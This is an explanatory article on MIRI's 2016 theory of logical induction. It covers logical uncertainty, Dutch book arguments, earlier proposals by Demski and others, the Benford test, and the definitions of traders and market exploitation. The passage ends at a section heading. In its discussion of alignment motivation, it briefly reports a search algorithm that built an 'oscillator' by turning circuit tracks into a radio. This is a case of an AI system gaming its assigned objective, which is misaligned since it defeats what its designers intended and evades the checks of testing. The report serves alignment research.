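# Logical induction: a solved problem in the mathematical study of AI alignment and what it shows

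## Uncertainty about mathematics and why alignment researchers studied it

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited time to think can assign probabilities to claims that it has not yet proved or refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in September 2016, with an algorithm that implements it. MIRI was then working on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. The problem that logical induction addresses is older than the field of AI alignment and can be stated without mentioning AI, but alignment researchers often cite the theory as a mathematical solution to a problem that their field posed itself.

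### Two ways of not knowing

A person can know exactly which program a computer runs and still be unable to say what it will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways this can happen. The program's input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and the person can resolve it only by looking at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and the person has not worked it out. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The person can resolve it with enough arithmetic, without observing anything new.

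The slides for a talk by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues, also titled *Logical Induction*, illustrate the difference with numbers. The probability that an unseen ten-sided die shows a 7 is 10%, and it stays at 10% after a day of thought. The probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 also starts at 10%, but it should fall to about 1% after a day's calculation and to zero with unlimited time, because the digit is not a 7. Many real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. For example, someone given a snapshot of the die might move from 10% to 15% by continuing to compute, without seeing anything new.

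Mathematicians often hold beliefs of this kind. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has tried to divide by anything. A reasonable guess at the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number, even though N is either prime or not. Other cases have no such formula. The twin prime conjecture, for example, claims that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. When Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gaps between primes in 2014, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture, but they had no rule for how much to raise it.

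### Why the laws of probability do not help

Probability theory is the natural place to look for such a rule. If a claim A implies a claim B, then B holds in every possibility where A holds, so P(A) ≤ P(B), where P(A) is the probability that a reasoner gives to A. Suppose B is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and that B is true. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever B is true, even if A has nothing to do with B. So "1+1=2" implies B, and anyone who is sure that 1+1=2 must be just as sure about the digit.

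If the digit is not a 7, the same argument shows that the claim "it is not a 7" must have probability 1, so B must have probability 0. Either way, a sensible person's answer of about 10% breaks the laws of probability.

Logicians call an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent if it obeys those laws: theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up. A coherent reasoner can be uncertain about sentences that the axioms leave open, but not about any sentence they settle, however long the proof. Coherence therefore assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes, which is called logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

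In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of the institute's papers. One reviewer objected that only *coherent* distributions force every provable claim to have probability 1. Soares (2016) conceded this in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Anyone can define a distribution with one variable named "φ" and another named "not φ" and leave the two unrelated, but then the names are only labels and the distribution is no use for reasoning about φ. A useful distribution has to keep some of the logical structure and drop the rest, and the difficulty is choosing which parts to keep. One option is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only after somebody has proved that A implies B. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this leaves open the original question of what the probabilities should be before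 there is a proof.

### Formal proof and its limits

A proof here means a formal proof, which is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. The axioms and rules make up a formal system, and they must be explicit enough for a machine to check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. The standard system for the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. It has a handful of axioms about counting, addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. This makes infinitely many axioms, but recognising one is a routine mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains.

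Peano arithmetic can express much more than sums. Numbers can encode programs and their outputs, so a claim such as "this program prints 0 when given 7" can be translated into arithmetic. Numbers can also encode proofs, so Peano arithmetic can express claims about what it can itself prove. A machine can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another for ever, but no machine can decide, for every sentence, whether a proof of it will eventually turn up.

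Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets a further limit. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and the theorem states that no consistent system with a certain modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have proved many systems consistent by other means, so the theorem does not make consistency unknowable, as people sometimes think. The limit matters when a reasoner accepts only proofs in one particular system and wants assurance that this system is consistent.

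### Bets that cannot win

The best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability is a betting argument from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In it, a person's probability for a claim is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain would pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one will pay out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

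The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem behind the argument, which is that a Dutch book exists against anyone whose prices break the axioms of probability. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no Dutch book exists against someone whose prices obey the axioms, given suitable restrictions on the bets. Many philosophers conclude from these two results that rational degrees of belief must be coherent.

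However, the argument demands too much when applied to π. Suppose a person prices "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" at 10 cents and meets someone who has looked the digit up. If it is a 7, the better-informed party buys the ticket and gains 90 cents. Otherwise, they sell the ticket and keep the 10 cents. Since the digit could never have been different, the loss counts as guaranteed, and the only complete protection is to know every mathematical fact that any bookie might know. The entry's discussion shows that this is an odd standard of rationality. Someone unsure of a logical truth could escape the loss with a lucky guess of 0 or 1, even though a middling probability would reflect the evidence better. A bookie may also need to know some very complicated logical truth to make the book at all.

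If bookies also have limited computing power, a reasoner might settle for being safe from bookies with such limits. The standard limit in computer science is polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n is never more than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. For the same input, a procedure that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about forty thousand years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. The 2016 criterion requires, roughly, that no polynomial-time betting strategy can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

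### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

MIRI's researchers also had a model for the kind of theory they wanted, an ideal method for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The method considers every program that might produce the sequence and gives each a starting weight that shrinks as the program gets longer. It then shifts weight away from programs that predict the observed bits badly, and forecasts the next bit by combining the programs' predictions according to their weights. Up to a constant amount of error, it does at least as well as any predictor that a computer could run. The method is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out exactly, however much time it has. Garrabrant and colleagues still count it as a useful theory, because its recipe of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics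 and machine learning.

Solomonoff's method handles uncertainty about *which* program is producing the data, but not about what a given program will output, which is the kind of uncertainty that matters for the digits of π. The method also fails when the data is itself mathematical. Soares considered a sequence of bits that reveals which sentences of arithmetic are true, and noted that the method gives probability zero to the axioms of Peano arithmetic all being true together. He attributed this to the infinitely many induction axioms, which the method treats as independent. A reasoner cannot update on an event of probability zero, so one using this method cannot take the axioms of arithmetic as given. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of the 2016 result, presents logical induction as the missing counterpart to Solomonoff's theory, an ideal for logical uncertainty that is computable but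 still far too slow to use.

### What MIRI wanted the theory for

MIRI released a technical research agenda in December 2014. MIRI retitled the paper "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting, according to a later note on its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Agent foundations is now the name for research that seeks mathematical definitions of reasoning, decision and goal-directedness, in the hope of making advanced AI understandable and safe. One of the agenda's six supporting papers was devoted to logical uncertainty.

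In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) begin their argument with the weakness of testing. They describe an experiment in which a search algorithm, tasked with building an oscillator, used the tracks of a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A system more capable than its makers could find much stranger solutions, with much worse consequences. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that its makers would need to understand why it should behave well, and that this begins with an exact description of the problem it is meant to solve.

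Soares and Fallenstein wanted foundations for general reasoning like those that had been developed for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to build, but people went on to use trees and backtracking to design chess programs and explain why they work. Almost any reasoning about a plan or a piece of software involves consequences that nobody has time to compute, so Soares and Fallenstein thought it vital that "the agent's logically uncertain reasoning is reliable and trustworthy".

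The most direct use of a theory of uncertainty about mathematics would be predicting what programs do. People also miss consequences of what they know, and a system that learns from them has to allow for this. MIRI's announcement of the 2016 paper gives the example of an AI system that infers what a person wants from their behaviour and sees them make a losing move at chess. If the system models people as logically omniscient, it will conclude that the person wanted to lose.

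Prediction is harder when the program is the reasoner's own successor. A system that designs a smarter version of itself cannot check in advance everything the new version will do, because if it could, the new version would not be smarter. It could try to argue instead that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor is therefore sound too. Gödel's theorem blocks this argument, as does a stronger result by Martin Löb, which Levine (2026) explains for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*. Löb showed that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. A system that proved this conditional for every φ would therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones. Humans mostly trust their own future judgement, and MIRI's researchers hoped that a reasoner that used probabilities could do so too.

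The remaining use is in choosing between actions. A deterministic program will take only one action. To compare it with the alternatives, the program must work out what would happen if it did something else. If it has access to its own code, this means supposing a mathematical falsehood, much like supposing that π begins with a 9. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the logic can't show which consequences the other action would have.

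Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. But the copy runs the same code, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Questions about what would follow if a settled mathematical fact were different are called logical counterfactuals, and Soares and Fallenstein thought a satisfactory theory of them would probably require a theory of logical uncertainty first. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of the same research programme, treats such puzzles as difficulties for any agent that is part of the world it acts on and must reason about itself as another physical system.

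Soares and his colleagues at MIRI studied sentences of logic because logicians had already developed the formal tools for stating claims like "this program outputs 7". They did not expect advanced AI to work by proving theorems, and Soares was almost certain that it would not. In a review, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers doubted that the puzzles about self-reference would ever cause problems for a practical system. Soares agreed with much of the review. He guessed that they really disagreed about how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of how the AI reasons. He expected it to be very hard, which was his reason for doing the mathematics early.

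In their slides, Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues describe MIRI's general approach as moving big questions about AI out of philosophical conversation and into mathematics and computer science. Ten years later, Levine is recruiting mathematicians on similar grounds, writing that preventing harm from AI is "in part a mathematical problem". Researchers hope to state at least some parts of alignment as exact mathematical problems and then solve them. The solutions should supply concepts that help people build AI systems they have good reason to trust.

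## How the problem was stated before 2016

MIRI's researchers knew what they wanted a theory of logical uncertainty for, but a mathematical problem also needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and nobody had one. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in the 2016 paper that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". So researchers listed desiderata, properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have, and studied which of them a reasoner could have at the same time.

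### Seventeen desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these requirements from the literature. Three concern consistency. A reasoner's probabilities should become coherent in the limit of unlimited thought and be roughly coherent before then, and no one should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. Four concern learning. The reasoner should give a claim it can't yet decide a probability of about 10% if similar claims have been true 10% of the time. About 30% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 30% should be true. Given enough time, it should predict sequences as well as Solomonoff's method does. As it checks more instances of a universal claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", its confidence should approach certainty.

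Two more criteria rule out dogmatism. A sentence should get probability 0 only if it has been disproved and probability 1 only if it has been proved, and the reasoner should give a nonzero probability to the infinitely many axioms of a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic all being true together. Another two concern evidence. Conditional probabilities should roughly obey Bayes' theorem, and a new theory should get credit for explaining old facts, as general relativity did for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Under two others, the reasoner should know its own beliefs and expect its later beliefs to be more accurate. Three more are that the method should be computable, run fast, and focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. The remaining criterion is that the reasoner should give sensible answers to questions about impossible situations, such as what would follow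 if Fermat's last theorem were false.

This list is far from a definition. Garrabrant and colleagues give it in everyday language, and they are not sure that everything on it is desirable. For example, a person can perhaps know something without knowing that they know it. Garrabrant and colleagues also call the requirement about frequencies hard to state formally and point to two separate attempts. Their slides list only thirteen desiderata instead of seventeen. Some of the seventeen contradict each other, so anyone who wanted a solution first had to decide which to give up.

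### From weaker coherence to random theories

The earliest proposals were for weaker kinds of coherence. I. J. Good suggested one in 1950 that a limited reasoner could satisfy. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested another in 1967, along with a weaker form of the Dutch book argument. That same year, the statistician Leonard Savage asked for a probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. Paul Christiano returned to the subject in a 2014 report for MIRI. Hacking and Christiano both proposed the option of requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only after finding a proof that A implies B.

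In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman studied probabilities over all the sentences of a formal language. He showed that a coherent assignment of probabilities is equivalent to a probability distribution over complete theories, where a complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms and contains either each sentence of the language or its negation. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the theories that contain it. Theorems have probability 1 because they belong to every complete theory, while a sentence that the axioms leave open belongs to only some of them, so its probability depends on the distribution.

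In 2012 Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, described a way to run such a lottery:

1. Draw a sentence at random, using a grammar that favours short sentences.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences already kept. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat for ever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. These probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent set of sentences, so the process will eventually draw it and keep it, which gives it probability 1. The process never keeps a contradiction. If A implies B, then once the process has kept A, it will always reject "not B" and must eventually keep B, so B is at least as probable as A.

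No program can carry out the second step exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation runs the lottery repeatedly. In each run it spends a limited time searching for contradictions, drops the latest sentence if it finds a contradiction, and stops when either A or "not A" turns up. This time limit rises with every run, so undetected contradictions become rare, and the share of runs that end with A converges to the right probability.

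Demski hoped that this would help describe how people reason about conjectures. People often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. In an example he borrows from Gaifman, Marin Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷−1 was prime, which mathematicians disproved only in 1903. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, this belief implies that 0 = 1. Demski's approximation can make the same kind of mistake. If the proof of a sentence is too long to find in the available time, the approximation treats the sentence like one with no proof and evaluates it by how well it fits the evidence.

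However, convergence guarantees very little about the probabilities a method assigns before the limit. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a method could give a provable sentence any probabilities until it finds the proof, then switch to 1, and still count as coherent in the limit. If the sentence is about the output of a program, the first sensible probability might arrive only after the program has run, when it is no longer needed. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) raises a similar objection to any probability that can only be computed in the limit. Nobody knows at any finite step how close the current value is to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low.

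Demski's lottery also handles frequencies badly. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, an online post about a 2013 meeting, gives an example. A reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ have some property, then considers an arbitrary number in that range with a short description. The sensible probability that this number has the property is 0.9, but Demski's method gives about 0.5. The sentence saying that the number has the property and the negation of that sentence are both short and both fit the evidence, so the lottery is about equally likely to draw either one first.

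### An impossible combination

Demski himself noted another defect. His reasoner's confidence in a universal claim does not approach 1, no matter how many instances are confirmed. The sentence "there is a counterexample" is consistent with any finite number of confirmed instances, so the lottery always has some chance of drawing it.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter and colleagues studied probabilities without this defect. They required the probability that every x has a property to equal the greatest lower bound of the probabilities that finitely many examples all have it, a condition that goes back to Gaifman. A reasoner who is certain of each instance must then be certain of the universal claim.

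In July 2013 Demski and Marcus Hutter discussed Gaifman's condition on a mailing list, in a thread that Laurent (2013) opened under the title *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*. Demski argued that no algorithm could even approximate probabilities that satisfy the condition. If calculation can settle whether any particular number has a property, a true claim that some number has it gets probability 1, because an example proves it. A true claim that all numbers have such a property also gets 1, by Gaifman's condition. These claims are the instances of more complicated ones, such as "for every x there is a y", so the same argument applies at the next level and every level after it. The reasoner therefore gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Mercier and colleagues prove this in full and combine it with Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic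 picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Formulas of arithmetic can describe the limit of any algorithm's output, so no algorithm can have these probabilities as its limit.

Hutter did not dispute the mathematics. He replied that he wanted to model induction, not uncertainty about unproved statements, and that he meant his probabilities as a theoretical gold standard, like Solomonoff's. He also knew of no other method that treated universal hypotheses correctly. Demski wanted something that a computer could at least approximate. They disagreed about which problem to solve, which neither could settle with a proof.

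A weaker requirement is that a reasoner approach certainty only about true universal claims whose instances a computer can check. At a MIRI workshop that same month, Will Sawin, then at Princeton, proved that even this has bad consequences. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the write-up by Sawin and Demski. They showed that, given some plausible coherence properties, such a reasoner must end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes, has this form.

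A sentence about the reasoner itself shows why something has to go wrong. Suppose an algorithm's probability for each sentence converges to a limit. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence G that means "For every threshold above zero, the algorithm's probability for G falls below it infinitely often." Since the probabilities converge, G is true exactly when the limit of its probability is 0.

Suppose that G is false. Then there is some threshold, say 1/1000, and some stage after which the probability of G never falls below it. A computer can check this claim stage by stage, so the reasoner must approach certainty that it is true. But the claim implies that G is false, so a coherent reasoner's probability for G must go to 0, which contradicts the supposition. So G is true, but its probability still goes to 0, which means the reasoner approaches certainty that a true sentence is false, without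 any disproof.

Therefore, no method that a computer can approximate can combine non-dogmatism, full confidence in checkable universal claims and a weak form of coherence. MIRI's researchers later dropped the requirement of full confidence in universal claims and kept the other two.

### Recognising patterns before there is a proof

The next step was to replace coherence in the limit with a standard that applies earlier. If a program f outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever on each input n, then the claims "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" cannot both be true. A good reasoner should give them probabilities that add up to at most 1 even before it has time to run f on n.

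In *Inductive Coherence*, which appeared in April 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. They considered sequences of sentences in which a program can write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, and looked at the probability that a method gives to the nth sentence at stage n. A method is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
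- If each sentence in such a sequence provably implies the next, the probabilities converge.
- Given three such sequences, if there is a proof for every n that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, their probabilities add up to a total that tends to 1. The proof need not show which one it is.

The third condition accounts for most of the definition's strength. One sequence can be any sequence of theorems that a program can write out quickly, and the other two can consist of contradictions. The contradictions get probabilities near 0, so the nth theorem must get a probability near 1 by about stage n. This holds even if the lengths of the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially and the proofs are far too long to find by then. The definition also implies coherence in the limit, because a sequence may repeat one sentence forever.

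Garrabrant and colleagues met the definition by changing Demski's lottery, a change Garrabrant also described in the forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior*. The new version draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences, possibly endless, and the lottery accepts or rejects the list as a whole. If a short program prints an endless list of theorems, the lottery will almost certainly draw it early, and since the program prints only theorems, it never conflicts with a consistent theory. Once the program is drawn, its theorems go into the theory as soon as it prints them, without waiting for individual proofs.

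The method is computable but far too slow to be practical. At stage n it runs 2ⁿ random programs for 2ⁿ steps each and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2ⁿ.

### Giving pseudorandom claims the right frequency

The other line of work dealt with claims like those about the digits of π, where there may be no useful pattern except a frequency. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) took its example from Benford's law, an observation about first digits. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30.1% of the time (exactly log₁₀(2)). The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

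The Benford test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first number is 27, and the second is about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it. Probably no one will ever know its first digit. For someone who has to answer quickly, the only reasonable probability that the first digit is a 1 is about 0.301. A method passes the test if the probability it assigns to a first digit of 1 converges to log₁₀(2) along the sequence, while it answers each question within a time limit fixed in advance.

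As the paper points out, this is easy to pass by cheating, since a programmer can just write the number 0.301 into the code. The general version of the test removes that option. It covers every sequence of provable or disprovable sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin to any observer with limited time. To make "looks like" exact, Garrabrant and colleagues let any program pick out some of the sentences within a time limit. If the coin's bias is p and r is the share of true sentences among the first m that the program picks, they require

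|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m

where k is the length of the program in bits and c is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks about as fast as the random fluctuations of a real coin, so real coin tosses would satisfy the condition with probability 1. If no program can find a selection on which a better bet than p exists, then p is the right answer, and a method passes the general test if its probabilities converge to p on every such sequence. Whether the first digits of the tower numbers form such a sequence is itself only a conjecture.

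The algorithm that passes the test estimates a sentence's probability from how often similar sentences have been true. Sentences count as similar if they belong to the same class, and each class is defined by a short program. A candidate probability is good if, for every class A containing the sentence, there is a simple class B, also containing it, such that the already decided sentences that belong to both have been true about as often as the candidate predicts. Large samples count for more than small ones. If the sentence belongs to a sequence that behaves like flips of a coin with bias p, the candidate p passes because that sequence can serve as B for every A. Candidates far from p fail because no B works for them when A is that sequence.

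### Two tests and one algorithm

The way each algorithm passes its own test is little help with the other. For the claim that a far digit of π is a 7, the lottery over programs has almost certainly drawn, by the relevant stage, a small program that prints only this claim and another that prints only its negation. The algorithm adds whichever statement comes first and is consistent with what is already in the theory. The theory therefore ends up containing either each claim or its negation, as inductive coherence requires, but nothing in the process moves the probability toward the observed frequency of 10%.

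The algorithm for the Benford test counts how often similar sentences have been true, but never compares its probabilities for logically related sentences. For a sentence that is neither provable nor disprovable, it has no such record to rely on. Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether the algorithm's probabilities converge across equivalent versions of such a sentence with more and more double negations in front. They ended the 2015 paper by asking whether any machine could both pass the general Benford test and converge to a coherent assignment of probabilities. *Inductive Coherence*, which appeared the following April, gave no way to reconcile the two approaches.

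MIRI later described this as the open problem that led to logical induction. Its researchers had not found either property very hard to achieve alone, and were surprised that their simple algorithms for the two were so incompatible. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI and the University of California, Los Angeles, arrived at logical induction while trying to achieve both at once. MIRI announced the result in September 2016, about six months after it first spoke publicly about the problem. Andrew Critch, whose slides presented the result, had not expected anyone to solve logical induction in this way for at least a decade.

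The problem had therefore been stated precisely only in part before it was solved. From October 2015 there was a precise yes-or-no question, and Garrabrant was working on something close to it. But that question came 65 years after Good's proposal and covered only a few of the seventeen desiderata. A method that met both of MIRI's tests would not necessarily have counted as a theory of good reasoning, since *Inductive Coherence* ends by saying that further constraints were probably necessary. Garrabrant's answer began with a different requirement, a limit on what efficient betting strategies can win from the reasoner. Hacking had asked for something similar in 1967, but neither of MIRI's tests mentions betting. The exact criterion for a solution was thus part of the discovery and came with the algorithm.

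## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

The logical induction criterion makes precise only one of the seventeen desiderata, that nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet that requirement and to be computable, without aiming for any of the others. The criterion treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet against the reasoner. To state the criterion exactly, we need to define how proofs arrive, what the prices are, how a betting strategy works and when a strategy has beaten the market.

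### Proofs, prices and plausible worlds

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains every sentence released by day n and no sentence is ever withdrawn. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another way to picture a deductive process is as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

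A market is a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, where Pₙ gives every sentence a rational price from 0 to 1 on day n. If the price of φ is 0.75, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75% and will buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm in the 2016 paper gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences on any one day, so its output resembles a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day.

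Garrabrant and colleagues make the reasoner write its prices down to separate what it believes now from what it could work out with more computing. Most people, for example, know that 1+1 is even, but they have to stop and count before they can say whether the sum of a long row of ones is even.

A bet on a conjecture may stay open for years, so the definitions also need a way to value shares before their payout is known. Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds for this, where a world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences of the language. On day n, a world is plausible if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the logical words "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, a plausible world that makes φ true must make "not φ" false.

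Plausible worlds do not have to satisfy any other constraint. Equations like "1+1=2" and sentences that begin with "there is" count as indivisible units, so "1+1=2" is false in some plausible worlds until the deductive process releases it. The definition is this permissive because a program can check whether a truth assignment to finitely many sentences fits Dₙ and the logical words, but no program can always tell whether it fits arithmetic. The deductive process rules out more worlds as it releases more theorems. If it eventually releases every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the worlds that are never ruled out are exactly those consistent with Peano arithmetic.

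### Traders

A trading strategy for day n is a rule that takes the prices up to and including day n and returns an order for shares in finitely many sentences, with negative numbers for sales. The strategy also records the cash paid or received. A trader is a sequence of such strategies, one for each day.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a trader that knows some arithmetic and thinks a market overprices Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trader buys four shares of "1+1=2", sells three of "1+1≠2" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. Like every order, this one is worth exactly what it costs at the day's prices. But once the deductive process releases "1+1=2", the four shares the trader bought are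 worth $4 and the three shares of "1+1≠2" it sold are worth nothing. Even if Goldbach's conjecture is true and the trader owes $1 on the share it sold, it gains 53 cents.

A trader is efficiently computable if some program writes out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy includes that day's prices as variables for the market to fill in, so the program does not have to calculate them, which may take far longer.

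### What it means to exploit a market

To judge a trader on day n, add up everything it has bought, sold and paid so far. Each plausible world then gives this total a value, by counting a share as $1 if its sentence is true in that world and as nothing otherwise. If T₁, …, Tₙ are the trader's orders and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is their combined value in a world W, the trader exploits the market when the set of numbers

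{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is some fixed sum that the trader never risks losing more than, and no limit on what it might gain.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its nine shares are worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth on day n is n × 50 cents. Its possible losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

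A trader can also exploit a market by buying only sentences that are never proved. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, which costs $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase for ever. No share ever pays out, but the gain still counts under the definition because each purchase gains at least $5 in every remaining plausible world.

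The lower bound rules out traders that get rich only by taking on more and more risk. For example, a trader might buy 10 shares at a low price and sell them at a higher one, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. Each batch makes a profit, but until the trader sells it, the batch is worth nothing in some plausible world. These possible losses grow without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market.

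A trader meets the condition on gains if its net worth can rise without limit in some plausible worlds, even if these are different worlds on different days. For example, a trader that spends a total of $1 on more and more shares of a sentence exploits the market as long as nobody refutes the sentence, even if nobody proves it either. This makes the criterion stricter, because a market must prevent even unlimited gains that may never be realized.

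### The criterion and the theorem

A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion.

Yuan describes this as a weak version of the "no Dutch book" condition. The classical condition forbids any guaranteed loss, however hard the bets are to find. The logical induction criterion allows a trader to take even a million dollars from a logical inductor, provided that the trader's possible winnings eventually stop growing or that it has to risk unlimited losses to keep winning.

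The choice of polynomial time matters less. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) calls it "not crucial to the definition". The longer paper explains that polynomial time has convenient mathematical properties, and that a stricter limit, such as a number of steps proportional to n², would give a faster but less capable inductor.

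However, a program can compute the market only if the traders have some time limit. The construction works through a list of all the traders the market has to withstand. Without a time limit, that list would have to contain every program that finishes its calculation each day, and no program can list them all without also including some that run forever. With a time limit, the construction can treat a program that takes too long as making no trade that day.

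### Why traders must respond continuously to prices

One more restriction on traders makes the theorem possible. A trader's orders may depend on today's prices, but the market sets those prices based on the traders' orders. Because of this circularity, there may be no acceptable price.

Gödel's methods let us write, for any computable market, a sentence χ that means "The price of χ today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a buyer profits. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and a seller profits. A trader that buys one share in the first case and sells one in the second therefore makes money at every possible price.

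Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this trader by requiring that orders depend continuously on prices, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. The closest permitted version buys one share at 49 cents or less and sells one at 51 cents or more. Between those prices, it shifts steadily from buying to selling. At exactly 50 cents it makes no trade, so if the market sets that price, the trader gains nothing even though χ is false.

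Garrabrant and colleagues make the rule exact by specifying which formulas a strategy may contain. A formula can use rational numbers and the prices of any sentences up to the current day. It can combine these by adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two values. It can also divide 1 by any quantity, after replacing any value below 1 with 1 to avoid division by zero. Every formula built this way is continuous, but a strategy can still approximate an abrupt threshold as closely as desired by making the steep part of its response narrower.

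This is like letting traders read prices only to finite precision. For each strategy, a small enough change in a price barely changes the order. The restriction rules out some profitable strategies, but without something like it, no market could withstand even the single trader that bets on χ.

### MarketMaker: prices that one trader cannot beat

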